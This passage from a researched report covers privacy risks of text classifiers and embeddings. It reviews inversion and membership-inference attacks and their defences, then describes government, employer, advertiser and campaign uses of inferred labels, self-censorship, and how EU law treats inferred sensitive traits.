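Morris and colleagues rebuilt 92 percent of Wikipedia passages exactly when the passages were 32 tokens long, or about 25 words. Longer texts were much harder. For an OpenAI embedding model, they recovered 61 percent of passages of about 32 tokens but only 8 percent of passages that averaged 81. However, an imperfect copy can still identify someone. They recovered only 26 percent of short extracts from clinical notes exactly, but 89 percent of the full names in them. (The names were invented replacements for the patients' real ones.)

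Newer commercial embeddings are also vulnerable. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tried to recover texts of 60 to 80 characters from the embeddings of three models. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, they recovered 47.4 percent of health-related prompts and 24.5 percent of general ones, ignoring capitalization. Stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of" may have made the health prompts easier to recover, and none of those prompts came from a patient's record. Training the attack on that model took about 62 hours on five graphics processors, which a criminal group or a curious company could afford.

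Attackers now need less preparation. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) presents a method that doesn't need a separate attack model for each embedding model, though it recovers a text's key meaning more reliably than its exact words. The attacks compared in *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) all require either access to the embedding model or some leaked texts paired with their embeddings.

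*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed how to recover information from embeddings without knowing which model produced them. Different models tend to place texts in similar positions relative to one another, so the researchers could train a program to translate an unknown model's embeddings into those of a known one. They then applied an existing inversion method. For some pairs of models, GPT-4o judged that the results revealed information about as many as 80 percent of 50 emails from the energy company Enron, including names, dates and lunch orders. Revealing some information is a much lower standard than rebuilding the text. The translation worked well when the program was trained on 50,000 embeddings from the unknown model but hardly at all with 10,000, so the attack is more of a threat to a stolen database than to a single intercepted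 message.

The usual defence is to add random noise to each embedding. When Morris and colleagues added a little, search quality fell by about 2 percent, while the standard measure of how closely the rebuilt text matched the original fell by 87 percent. But they tested the defence against an attacker who ignored the noise. In *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) built an attack that first estimates the noise and removes it, without access to any clean embeddings. Their reconstructions scored about two and a half times as high as the older method's on the same kind of measure. The reconstructions were still only partial, so noise helps, but less than it first appeared to.

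*Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) describes another defence, which multiplies the embeddings by a secret factor. If the factor is a single positive number and the original embeddings all had the same length, an attacker can undo the multiplication by rescaling the embeddings. Elaasar and Lopes recommend the safer approach of protecting stored embeddings as carefully as the source text and deleting them on the same schedule.

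### Testing who was in the training set

A classifier can reveal who is in its training data even if the company that built it never releases that data. In membership inference, an attacker who has a text tests whether the model was trained on it. The attack works because models tend to make more confident predictions about examples from their training data.

*Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) introduced a way to recognise this extra confidence. The attacker trains several imitations of the target, called shadow models, on data they chose. Because they know which texts each shadow model was trained on, they can train another program to tell from a model's output whether a text was in its training data. The attacker then applies that program to the target's outputs.

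A later method compares the target with a reference model that has not seen the text:

signal = log p(target) − log p(reference)

Each p is the probability the model gives to the text's correct label. If the target gives Dana's Monday message a 95 percent probability of "distress" and the reference gives it 55 percent, the signal is 0.55, which suggests the target has memorised the message. If both models give 98 percent to "I have been diagnosed with depression", the signal is zero, because any competent model would label that sentence correctly.

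Ambiguous messages are the most exposed to membership inference, which tests whether a text was in a classifier's training data. Hughes, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers*, used a separate classifier to find the texts that were hardest to label and attacked only those. One target was a depression classifier trained on posts from r/depression and other health forums. The comparison method had an AUC of 0.61 to 0.65 on ordinary posts and 0.867 on the hard ones.

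The fact that someone's text was used to train a classifier can itself be sensitive. Suppose a clinic trains a depression classifier on messages from its patients. Someone who has one of Dana's messages, perhaps a former partner, could test whether it was in the training data and learn that she was a patient there, even if the message never mentions illness. If the clinic also included messages from healthy volunteers, the attacker would also need to work out which label her message had. In the r/depression test, the attack would reveal little because anyone could already read the posts.

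Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats*, doubt that membership inference is much of a threat. They examined 13 well-known attacks and found that none worked reliably and without excessive computation on an accurate model that had not memorised its data. One problem is that most texts an attacker might test were never in the training set. For example, the attack by Hughes and colleagues on a classifier for users who may need emotional support detected 19 percent of the distressed conversations in the training set and wrongly flagged 5 percent of those outside it. If one in ten of the conversations an attacker tested had been in the training set, only 30 percent of the positive results would be correct. Ordinary classifiers may leak even less. Novak and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks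 on NLP Text Classifiers*, attacked two sentiment classifiers with a simpler method and got AUCs of 0.56 and 0.58, barely better than guessing.

Jebreel and colleagues call an attack reliable only if its precision is at least 95 percent. That is a sensible standard for proof, but a suspicious partner might act on much weaker evidence. Also, many of the datasets they reviewed contained images or shopping records, so their conclusion may not hold for classifiers trained on small collections of intimate messages.

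Some precautions reduce leakage with little or no harm to the classifier's performance. Developers who have few examples of people in crisis sometimes copy them to balance the training data. Hughes and colleagues found that using four copies of each example raised the attack's average AUC on hard texts by 0.14, while using paraphrases lowered it by 0.10 and improved the classifier. Novak and Abusaqer reduced leakage from one classifier by training it for two rounds instead of three, with almost no loss of accuracy.

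Developers can also look for vulnerable texts before the model memorises them. In *Predicting memorization within Large Language Models fine-tuned for classification*, Dentan, Buscaldi and colleagues (2024) paused training early and looked for examples whose labels were surprising given what the model had learned so far. With their recommended settings, they caught 66 percent of the examples that the finished model would memorise and wrongly flagged 23 percent of the rest. A developer could remove or disguise the flagged texts, but about a third of the vulnerable ones would remain.

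Adding noise to the classifier's scores also helps. Hughes and colleagues found that a small amount lowered the attack's AUC by 2 to 5 percentage points and the classifier's accuracy by less than one point. But if the service draws new noise for each request, an attacker can submit the same text many times and average out the noise.

### Classification on the device

If the whole classifier runs on Dana's phone, neither her message nor its embedding has to reach the company. The phone could show her the helpline number and then delete the score, so nobody else would know the program had flagged anything.

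A model that runs on a phone has to be small enough for the phone's memory and battery, which may make it less accurate. Anyone with the app can also study the model, run membership tests on it or look for wording that it misses. A compromise is to run the first part of the model on the phone and send the resulting numbers to a larger model in the cloud. But those numbers are a kind of embedding, and Song and Shmatikov's results show that they can reveal traits the service does not need.

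On-device classification also provides little privacy if the app reports its result. If Dana's phone sends "distress, 0.81" to a forum, the forum's operators can learn what she was trying to keep private, even though her message stayed on her phone.

### Classification of encrypted text

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers that it cannot read. Dana's phone encrypts her message, the server computes an encrypted score, and only the phone has the key to decrypt that score.

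Multi-party computation instead divides the data between organisations that promise not to pool it. For example, each of the word-counting classifier's four informative words occurs once in Dana's post about murdering the printer. The phone splits each count of 1 into two random numbers that add up to 1 and sends one to each organisation's server.

| Word | Weight | Server A receives | Server B receives |
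|---|---|---|---|
| murder | 2.0 | 7 | −6 |
| damn | 1.2 | −3 | 4 |
| swear | 0.5 | 5 | −4 |
| printer | −0.4 | 2 | −1 |
| Weighted total | | 12.1 | −8.8 |

Neither server's column on its own reveals which words Dana used. Real systems draw the shares from a far larger range. The two totals add up to 3.3, and adding the bias of −2.5 gives 0.8, the same result as on the readable post.

Additions and multiplications by known weights are easy to do this way, but a transformer also needs many operations that are much harder on encrypted or divided data. A classification that takes a fraction of a second on readable text can take minutes. Developers often replace the hardest operations with approximations, which may reduce accuracy. With multi-party computation, the servers also have to exchange a lot of data, and they can reconstruct the message if they collude.

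Even when the text is encrypted, whoever receives the label can read it. An employer that gets a weekly label of "distressed" or "not distressed" for each member of staff has the sensitive information without reading a message. If the employer could also choose the classifier's weights, it could use the score to find out whether an employee had written "pregnant", by giving that word a high weight and every other word a weight of zero. Users therefore need to know who can decrypt the result and who decides what the classifier looks for.

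### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect the finished model. In the usual method, the training program caps the influence of each example on every update and then adds random noise. In its simplest form, the guarantee is

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

D and D′ are training sets that differ by one example, M is the training process and S is any set of possible outcomes. The smaller ε is, the less the outcome can depend on that example.

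The differential privacy guarantee also limits membership inference, because studying the model can multiply an attacker's odds by at most e^ε. If the attacker starts out 10 percent sure that Dana's message was in the training set, the odds are 1 to 9, and studying the model can raise them to at most e^ε to 9.

| ε | Highest possible certainty afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 3 | 69% |
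| 8 | 99.7% |

These are worst cases, and actual attacks usually achieve less. Still, "trained with differential privacy" means little unless the developer also states ε. The developer should also state what counts as one example, because if the guarantee covers single messages and the training set contains ten from Dana, an ε of 1 per message becomes an ε of 10 for Dana.

The noise makes training slower and the classifier less accurate. It can hide patterns that appear in only a few examples, so accuracy may fall most for small groups, including speakers of dialects that classifiers already misjudge. Jebreel and colleagues think the threat is too weak to justify these drawbacks, and point out that even a 1 percent loss of accuracy can matter when doctors diagnose rare diseases. Their argument is stronger for a classifier trained on public reviews than for one trained on messages from a crisis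 line, where fear of exposure could stop people from seeking help.

Differential privacy protects the people whose data trained the classifier, not the people whose text the classifier later analyzes. Even if differential privacy works perfectly, the company still has a program that infers depression from Dana's next message.

### Short retention and reporting only totals

A company could reduce what it can leak or hand over by deleting texts and embeddings as soon as it returns the score, and log entries after a few days. This matters even for services that do not set out to profile anyone, because sensitive labels can accumulate in their logs, like the political counts that X's code can record. But a forum that deletes everything cannot investigate complaints or measure its classifier's errors, and Dana could not challenge a decision if the forum had deleted the records behind it. Deleting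 its own records also doesn't remove copies the forum passed on or anything a model memorised in training.

Some organisations need only totals, such as how many users seem distressed each week, but totals can still expose individuals. Suppose a firm reports that its software flagged 7 of its 40 employees in one week, and separately reports that it flagged 6 of the 39 full-time employees that same week. If Dana is the only part-time employee, anyone who subtracts one figure from the other learns that the software flagged her. Refusing to report on small groups would not prevent this, because both groups are large.

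Differential privacy can protect totals too, by adding random noise to each one. With a standard method and an ε of 0.5, the reported number is off by two on average. An error of that size matters little to a platform counting thousands of users, but it makes a count of seven unreliable. The firm also has to limit how many reports it issues, because the noise averages out over repeated reports on the same people. And if the software flags 38 of 40 employees, a manager who sees the total learns something about nearly every one of them, with or without the noise.

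## What governments, employers, advertisers and campaigns do with inferred labels

An inferred label is most harmful when someone with power over the writer acts on it. Court records describe such uses almost step by step in a few American immigration cases, but for many other programmes the only public evidence is a contract notice or a company's sales claims.

### Visa holders in the United States

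In March 2025, senior officials told Axios that the State Department would cancel the visas of foreigners who appeared to support Hamas or other designated terrorist groups, under a programme called "Catch and Revoke" (*Scoop*, 2025). The programme included AI-assisted reviews of the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders. Officials were looking mainly for posts written after Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, and could revoke the visa of anyone whose post seemed to endorse the attack.

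The security case rests on American law, which allows the government to exclude or deport noncitizens who endorse terrorist activity. A senior official told Axios that it would be negligent to ignore publicly available information about visa applicants when AI tools can help review it. The argument has some force, since consular staff cannot read every applicant's posts, and praise for a massacre is relevant to whether a country should admit the writer. But it holds only if the software, or the official who instructs it, can tell support for Hamas from criticism of Israel.

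"Pro-Hamas" is a judgement, like "toxic", and there is no record to check it against. A trial in Boston in July 2025 showed that officials applied the term loosely. The American Association of University Professors, one of the plaintiffs, summarises the evidence in its *Plaintiffs-Appellees’/Cross-Appellants’ Principal and Response Brief* (2026). John Armstrong, the senior official in the State Department's consular bureau, had no formal guidance on what counted as antisemitism or support for terrorism and decided for himself. He considered denouncing Zionism or calling Israel an "apartheid state" a potential ground for deportation. A language model given his definition would apply it to every account it processed.

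The best-documented cases, however, began with a website and human analysts. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security took more than 5,000 names from Canary Mission, a site that lists people it considers anti-American, anti-Israel or antisemitic. A special team then wrote reports on about 200 protesters. The reports included unverified accusations, which were repeated as fact in letters recommending action to the State Department, so an unchecked label could lead to an arrest. This account comes from one side's legal brief, but the brief relies on the trial judge's findings, which it says the government does not explicitly contest on appeal.

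Rümeysa Öztürk, a doctoral student at Tufts University, co-wrote an opinion article criticising the university's president for rejecting student resolutions, some of them about divestment. A State Department memo acknowledged that Homeland Security had supplied no evidence that she had done anything antisemitic or publicly supported terrorism. Armstrong wrote "actions, not words" in the margin and approved the cancellation of her visa. Agents arrested her, and she spent about six weeks in detention. Mahmoud Khalil, a permanent resident who had recently graduated from Columbia University, spent more than three months in detention after officials relied partly on his Canary Mission profile.

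The U.S. Attorney for the Southern District of New York's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026) states that officials did not use any surveillance technology or screening programme to identify three of the permanent residents among those targeted. If this is correct, these cases are strong evidence of what officials may do with a political label, but not of how accurately AI assigns one.

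Routine screening affects many more people. According to the same memorandum, the State Department ordered social media checks for some student visa applicants in March 2025, extended them to all student and exchange applicants in June, and added skilled workers on H-1B visas in December. The immigration service, which handles work permits and citizenship applications, completed 12,502 individual checks in the 2025 fiscal year. The lawyers stress that consular officers may not revoke a visa on mere suspicion. They also note that the unions now suing over the checks name nobody who lost an immigration benefit because of the immigration service's vetting.

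Visa applicants cannot safely avoid these checks by hiding their online activity. The State Department told student applicants to make their profiles public. In a pilot programme for people going to Harvard, it also told officers to consider whether having a private account or no online presence affected an applicant's credibility. Deleting revealing posts protects someone from profiling by strangers, but a visa officer might find an empty account suspicious.

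### What American courts have ruled

On September 30, 2025, Judge William Young ruled for the professors. He found that officials had pursued a policy of arresting and deporting noncitizens for pro-Palestinian advocacy to silence others, and that this violated the First Amendment. In January 2026 he declared the policy unconstitutional and set it aside, but did not issue the injunction the professors wanted. They argue that they still need one because the government denies that the policy exists.

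Young also issued a special order to protect the associations' members by letting them quickly challenge changes to their immigration status, but the appeals court has suspended it. The Knight Institute, the free-speech organisation that brought the case, says on its page *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio* that both sides have filed written arguments and are waiting for a hearing date.

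A second lawsuit concerns the software more directly. Three labour unions, represented by the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), sued in October 2025. EFF's *United Auto Workers v. U.S. Department of State* (2025) sets out their claim that the government uses AI to find and punish noncitizens whose views it dislikes. The government replies that no single programme exists and that the unions have combined separate activities by several agencies, which use different technologies for different purposes.

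On October 1, 2026, Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to dismiss the unions' case (EFF, 2026). The ruling does not establish that the programme works as the unions allege. If the government later has to hand over documents in the case, they may show for the first time how often software flagged someone and what officials did next.

People already facing deportation may find it harder to get a hearing on a free speech claim. In Khalil's case, a federal appeals court ruled in 2026 that the trial court had no authority to decide his challenge, because the law sends such questions through the immigration courts first. A person who eventually wins there may have spent months in detention.

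Officials have also excluded people for their work rather than their posts. The State Department had a policy of denying visas to people who research disinformation or moderate online content, which would include some people who study toxicity classifiers. Techdirt reported in July 2026 that a federal court had ruled against the policy.

In these rulings, the judges objected to what officials did to people because of their opinions. None of the rulings prohibits the government from running a classifier on public posts.

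### Governments that monitor their critics

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has looked for software that labels opinions about the agency. In 2025 it asked companies to bid for work that included analysing "social media sentiment (i.e., positive, neutral, and negative)", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Stop the Chill* (2026).

ICE wanted contractors to watch platforms including Facebook, Reddit and Bluesky in real time and report every day on "negative references to ICE", according to an investigation by the *Christian Science Monitor* and the University of California, Berkeley, published on December 1, 2026 (Wilkins, *ICE Deploying Tech to Monitor Social Media Constantly*, 2026). *UC Berkeley Investigation Finds ICE Plans to Monitor Social Media Users* (Maxwell, 2026) adds that contractors may build profiles that include people's locations and deleted messages.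 ICE hired Amivero on an order worth up to $8.19 million, according to YAC News' *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (2026).

ICE's stated purpose is to identify threats and dangerous activities that could disrupt its lawful work. Its officers do receive threats, and the agency has good reason to look for them, but sentiment is a poor way to find them. Suppose 100,000 posts criticise ICE and ten of them contain a real threat. A program that identified negative posts perfectly would return the ten threats along with 99,990 posts that only criticised the agency. It could also miss threats that don't sound negative, such as a cheerful message that gives an officer's home address.

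These documents show what ICE asked for and whom it hired, but not how accurate the contractor's labels are or whether anyone has suffered because of one. According to a document described in *ICE social media monitoring faces First Amendment lawsuit* (Krištopaitytė, 2026), ICE says that people who object can opt out by not posting. Not posting would protect their privacy, but it would also take them out of public debate.

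Monitoring of this kind has taken place under presidents of both parties. In March 2021, under President Biden, the US Postal Service's Internet Covert Operations Program used AI-enabled tools to follow right-leaning accounts on Parler and Telegram that were discussing protests against lockdowns and 5G mobile networks. The Postal Service said the work was meant to protect its staff and buildings, but its inspector general concluded in 2022 that some of the programme's searches had exceeded its legal authority. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for limits on such tools, mentions no action against the people who wrote the posts.

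Outside the United States, it can be hard to confirm that such tools even exist. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, concludes that British intelligence agencies can probably use AI to analyse sentiment, map relationships and identify targets. The group based this on leaked documents, procurement notices and officials' speeches. It also found that British rules on AI largely exempt the agencies. Secrecy has a reasonable purpose, since a terrorist who knew what a program flags could avoid detection. But it also means that anyone the program mislabels will probably never find out.

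### Job applicants and workplace chat

Employers can buy reports on applicants from screening companies, which search public accounts and flag posts that their software classes as threatening, harassing or intolerant, among other categories. A manager who sees only the flag "threatening language" would not know whether the applicant had threatened a person or an object, such as a printer.

In 2018 the *Washington Post* described Predictim, an early service that rated babysitters' character by scanning their social media accounts. It scored their risk of drug abuse, bullying and having a "bad attitude". One babysitter received a slightly raised score for bullying and disrespect, without explanation. After the coverage, Facebook and Twitter restricted the company's access to their data.

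There is little evidence that reading applicants' posts helps employers choose better staff. In *Social Media for Selection?*, Van Iddekinge, Lanivich and colleagues (2016) had recruiters rate the Facebook profiles of students looking for jobs, then asked the students' later supervisors to rate their job performance. The two sets of ratings were unrelated, and the recruiters tended to favour women and White applicants. The study tested human recruiters, but a classifier trained to imitate their ratings would have both faults.

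Politics can also count against a job applicant. For *Does Politics Influence Hiring?* (2015), Gift and Gift sent invented résumés to employers in a strongly Democratic county and a strongly Republican one. Applicants whose résumés hinted at the locally unpopular party were less likely to hear back than applicants whose résumés gave no hint. An employer who used a classifier to infer applicants' politics could discriminate in the same way against people who had left it off their résumés.

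Employers can monitor what their staff write at work. CNBC reported in 2024 that companies including Walmart, Delta and Starbucks used software from a firm called Aware to analyse messages on services such as Slack and Microsoft Teams. Aware's models measured employees' mood and screened messages for bullying, harassment and other toxic behaviour. Aware said that its analytics tool did not name individuals, although a separate investigation tool could do so in circumstances the client had defined.

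Employers have a duty to prevent harassment, which victims often do not report. Monitoring staff messages with a toxicity classifier might reveal a manager who humiliates junior staff in private. It would also expose everyone to the classifier's errors. Toxicity classifiers flag some dialects too often, and colleagues who joke roughly with each other could end up with disciplinary records. Reporting only a team's average mood gives individuals limited privacy when the team is small.

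No one knows how many people have lost a job or an offer because of such software. Applicants rarely learn why they were rejected, so neither they nor researchers can easily count the mistakes.

### Keeping advertisements away from illness and politics

Advertisers can use mood to help judge who is likely to buy. In 2017 *The Australian* published details of an internal document in which Facebook told an advertiser that it could determine when teenagers felt "insecure" or "worthless". Facebook replied that the analysis used anonymous, aggregated data and that the company did not let advertisers target people by their emotional state. The document shows that Facebook inferred feelings from young people's activity on its service, but not that any teenager saw an advertisement because of those inferences.

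Chatbots have made the question more pressing because people describe their problems to them in detail. In October 2025, Meta announced that it would use conversations with its AI assistant to personalise advertisements, except on subjects including health, political views and religion. In January 2026, OpenAI announced a test of advertisements in ChatGPT and promised not to place them near sensitive subjects such as health, mental health and politics.

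Both promises require the company to detect the subjects it is avoiding. Suppose Dana tells a chatbot that she feels sick every morning and asks what she could eat. A program has to classify the conversation as health-related before it can block an advertisement for ginger tablets. It may assign the conversation a score, such as "health, 0.92", and block the advertisement if the score is above a threshold.

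This protects Dana from seeing advertisements based on her symptoms, but the company has now created a health label for her conversation. If it logs the label, anyone with access to the log could use it to find people who may be ill.

If the threshold is low, the program will label many harmless conversations as medical, and the company will lose money each time it needlessly withholds an advertisement. Raising the threshold reduces these errors but makes the program miss more sensitive conversations, so someone describing a binge might see an advertisement for diet pills. Users therefore need to know how often the filter fails, as well as what the company promises in its policy.

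The two promises also differ in scope, since OpenAI's limited where an advertisement could appear and Meta's limited which subjects could influence the choice of advertisement. An advertisement can satisfy a rule about placement and still be chosen because of something the person said elsewhere. Excluding named subjects also does little to prevent inference. A system that ignored every mention of pregnancy could still infer it from requests for bland recipes and loose trousers, much as Target did from purchases of lotion and vitamins.

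### What advertisements reveal about the people who see them

A platform's delivery system chooses advertisements based on who has responded to them before, so a student and a retired farmer see different ones. An outsider who can see someone's advertisements may therefore be able to infer things about that person, even if the person has never posted anything.

*When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), a study led by Baiyu Chen of the University of New South Wales, tested whether an AI model could infer people's traits from the advertisements they saw. It used more than 435,000 Facebook advertisements that 891 Australians had seen and donated to a research project. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash first wrote a structured summary of the pictures and text in each advertisement. The researchers then gave the model one person's sequence of summaries and asked it to predict traits such as age, education and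 party preference. The model had no access to the person's posts or browsing history.

A model that looked at the advertisements from short browsing sessions correctly inferred gender 59 percent of the time, employment 48 percent and party preference 35 percent, according to Help Net Security's *Privacy risks sit inside the ads that fill your social media feed*. It beat guesses based on population statistics and often matched or beat people who looked at the same advertisements. It cost 223 times less than human analysis and was 52 times as fast.

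The researchers write that language models can "accurately reconstruct" private traits, which is too strong for these figures. Random guessing would identify gender correctly about half the time. Party preference is harder to guess because Australia has several parties, but a label that is wrong for 65 people in 100 is a poor basis for profiling someone. The finding still matters because the method is inexpensive to run and picks up some signal. In 2022 Meta stopped letting advertisers select people by sensitive categories such as political belief, but the advertisements people received still contained some information about their politics.

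The researchers say the most likely attacker would be the maker of a browser extension. Translation tools, coupon finders and ad blockers need permission to read web pages, so one of them could also secretly collect the ads. The researchers demonstrated the inference but did not report finding an extension that does this. In ADM+S Centre's *Think online ads are harmless?* (2026), Chen advises people to limit what their extensions may read, but adds that users cannot solve the problem without better safeguards from the platforms.

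### Cambridge Analytica and political targeting

Cambridge Analytica, a British consulting firm, made political profiling notorious. It obtained Facebook data through a personality quiz app that an academic, Aleksandr Kogan, had set up. Several hundred thousand people installed the app, and Facebook's rules at the time also gave it access to data about their friends. Facebook later estimated that the firm might have received information on up to 87 million people, almost none of whom had taken the quiz.

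Cambridge Analytica advertised its ability to predict voters' personalities and choose messages to suit them. It worked for Ted Cruz and then Donald Trump in the 2016 American presidential election. The firm closed in 2018 after a scandal over its use of Facebook data, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty to settle an American privacy case.

We know much more about the data the firm took than about what it achieved with it. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, examined the firm's computers and reported in 2020 that its methods were mostly standard. Its models had some success with the people whose data had trained them but were probably much less accurate for anyone else, and some of its staff doubted them. There is no good evidence that its personality profiles changed the result of the election. The people in its files lost control of their data whether or not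 the predictions were right.

Experiments on targeted messages give mixed results. In *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) showed advertisements to more than 3.5 million people on Facebook. They inferred personality from Likes and matched the advertisements to it, for example by showing extraverts a beauty advertisement about dancing in a crowd. People shown matched advertisements made up to 50 percent more purchases than people shown mismatched ones. Eckles, Gordon and Johnson objected in a 2018 reply that Facebook's software decided who saw each advertisement, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The advertisements were also for cosmetics and games, which people choose less carefully than they choose a president.

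Tailoring political messages seems to bring only a small and unreliable advantage. Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, found that choosing the best message for each kind of voter could persuade more than showing everyone the same one. But this was mainly true for one of the two policies they tested, and using more than one trait did not increase the advantage. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 write messages for 8,587 people, some of whom got messages based on their personal details. The messages changed people's opinions, but the tailored ones were no more persuasive than the others.

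Conversation may offer more room for tailoring. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues ran short online debates in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents when it was given facts such as the participant's age and party, and about as persuasive without them. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues reported a much larger British experiment in which personalisation had only a small effect. The way developers trained and instructed the models mattered more.

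In the experiments by Salvi and by Hackenburg and Margetts, participants stated their own traits. A campaign that relies on inferred traits will sometimes send the wrong message, and its average gain for each voter is then

gain = q × g − (1 − q) × c

Here q is the probability that the label is right, g is the support a well-matched message gains over a general one, and c is the support a badly matched message loses. If g is two points and c is eight, a campaign whose labels are right 80 percent of the time gains nothing on average over sending everyone the general message.

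*Targeted Campaign Appeals and the Value of Ambiguity* (Hersh and Schaffner, 2013) found that voters who received an appeal meant for another group punished the candidate enough to cancel out the benefit of targeting. This gives campaigns a reason to use inferred labels cautiously, at least for messages that name a group.

Campaigns can also use political labels to decide whom to remind to vote and whom to leave alone. In 2020 Britain's Channel 4 News reported on a leaked database from Trump's 2016 campaign that listed 3.5 million Black Americans under "Deterrence", apparently meaning that the campaign hoped they would stay at home. The broadcaster could not show how many did so as a result. The case still illustrates why political labels can be harmful even when tailored persuasion has weak results.

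### Harm from correct labels and from wrong ones

Some labels harm people because they are wrong. The babysitter whom Predictim scored as disrespectful could not find out what she had supposedly done. Öztürk lost her visa although, according to the memo about her, there was no evidence for the central accusation. Better classifiers, human review and a chance to see and challenge the label would reduce this kind of harm.

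Correct labels can also harm people, and greater accuracy makes this harm worse. If an employer rejects Republicans, a perfect classifier will identify every Republican who applies. A government that punishes critics can use accurate labels in the same way. The professors who feared deportation did hold the views that officials were looking for, so a right to correct errors would not help them. They need limits on who may infer their views or on how the inferences may be used.

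The distinction also affects how to read accuracy figures. The party predictions in the advertisement study were wrong for 65 percent of people, so they are a poor basis for any decision about an individual, such as an employer's decision to reject supporters of one party. Someone who did not care about mistakes could still use the predictions, and people would then suffer for the opinions assigned to them, whether or not they held those opinions.

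### Self-censorship

People who expect to be watched may stop saying what they think, which lawyers call a chilling effect. An announcement that AI is reviewing students' accounts can have this effect if students believe it, even if the program does not work or has not yet read a post.

The strongest evidence comes from the Boston trial, where witnesses testified under oath and faced questions from the government's lawyers. Nadje Al-Ali, a professor of Middle East studies at Brown University and a permanent resident, had often signed open letters about Israel and the Palestinians. After the arrests she stopped signing them, stayed away from protests, changed her travel plans and gave up research projects. Judge Young believed her and found that other noncitizen scholars had withdrawn in similar ways. The projects Al-Ali gave up included academic research on Hamas and Israel, which an informed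 public might want to read. Losing that research goes beyond deterring people from endorsing terrorism, which a government may be entitled to do.

Three union surveys suggest that the effect is wider. The unions asked members whether they had changed their use of social media because of the alleged surveillance programme. The unions' complaint gives the results, and the government's memorandum repeats them.

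| Union | Members who knew of the programme | Of these, changed their behaviour | Noncitizens who answered | Of these, changed their behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Auto Workers | 770 | 471 (61%) | 257 | 217 (84%) |
| Communications Workers of America | 126 | 41 (33%) | 9 | 4 (44%) |
| American Federation of Teachers | 1,008 | 332 (33%) | 54 | 43 (80%) |

Most of the 844 people who reported a change were apparently citizens, whom the government cannot deport. Many of the teachers said they feared scrutiny of their relatives, colleagues or students as well as themselves. The changes most often concerned criticism of the Trump administration or Israel.

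The percentages probably exaggerate how common self-censorship is. Of the teachers' union's 1.8 million members, 1,655 answered, and frightened members had more reason to reply than indifferent ones. The unions were also collecting evidence for a lawsuit, and people cannot always tell why they posted less. The surveys are good evidence that hundreds of members say they held back, but not that a third of all teachers did.

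Records of behaviour avoid some of these problems because nobody has to remember or explain what they did. *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (Penney, 2016) compared visits to Wikipedia articles before and after June 2013, when newspapers revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Visits to terrorism-related articles fell after the revelations, though a study of this kind cannot completely rule out that interest in those subjects was falling for other reasons.

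Self-censorship can spread to subjects that no classifier was set to detect. Some members of the teachers' union told the union that they were attending fewer meetings and union-led protests or had turned down leadership roles. Noncitizen members of the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) kept their cameras off in online meetings or left the association.

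## How the law treats inferred traits

Suppose the company running Dana's forum writes "Democrat, 0.7" and "depression, 0.6" next to her username. She has told nobody how she votes, and she has never had depression. Does the law protect these entries as it would a party membership list or a medical file, even though both are guesses and the second is wrong?

Courts in the European Union have extended the rules on sensitive data to inferred traits, so the law there generally protects them. In the United States, protection depends on the state, the trait and who holds the inferred label.

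### Sensitive data in the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has been the EU's main privacy law since 2018. It applies to companies established in the EU wherever their users live, so if an Irish company ran the forum, the GDPR would protect Dana even though she is American. It covers any information about an identifiable person, and a username is often enough to identify someone. It does not apply to people acting for purely personal reasons, such as a former partner who asks a chatbot to profile Dana out of curiosity.

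Under the GDPR, a company may profile people if it has one of six legal grounds. These include the person's consent and the company's "legitimate interests", provided the person's rights do not outweigh those interests.

The GDPR has stricter rules for what it calls special categories of data. Article 9, quoted in the CJEU's *Schrems v Meta* (2024), prohibits processing personal data "revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs". It also prohibits processing data about health and sex life, among other things. The two exceptions that matter most for online text apply when the person has given explicit consent or has "manifestly made public" the data.

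This list includes political opinions and health but not rudeness, so a toxicity score is ordinary personal data, at least until someone uses it to guess a listed trait, such as ethnicity from dialect.

### What counts as revealing a trait

In three cases, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations bind national courts, interpreted "revealing" broadly to include data from which someone could work out a trait, as well as data that state it outright.

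A Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online, including the names of spouses and partners. In *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) concluded that publishing those names seemed to go further than the fight against corruption strictly required. De Bandt's *The Court of Justice of the EU interprets the notion of special* explains that the court also treated the names as sensitive data, because a partner's name can indirectly disclose a person's sexual orientation. In *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data*, the law firm Van Bael & Bellis warned its clients that deleting sensitive fields from a database might no longer be enough, since machine learning can infer the same traits from proxies.

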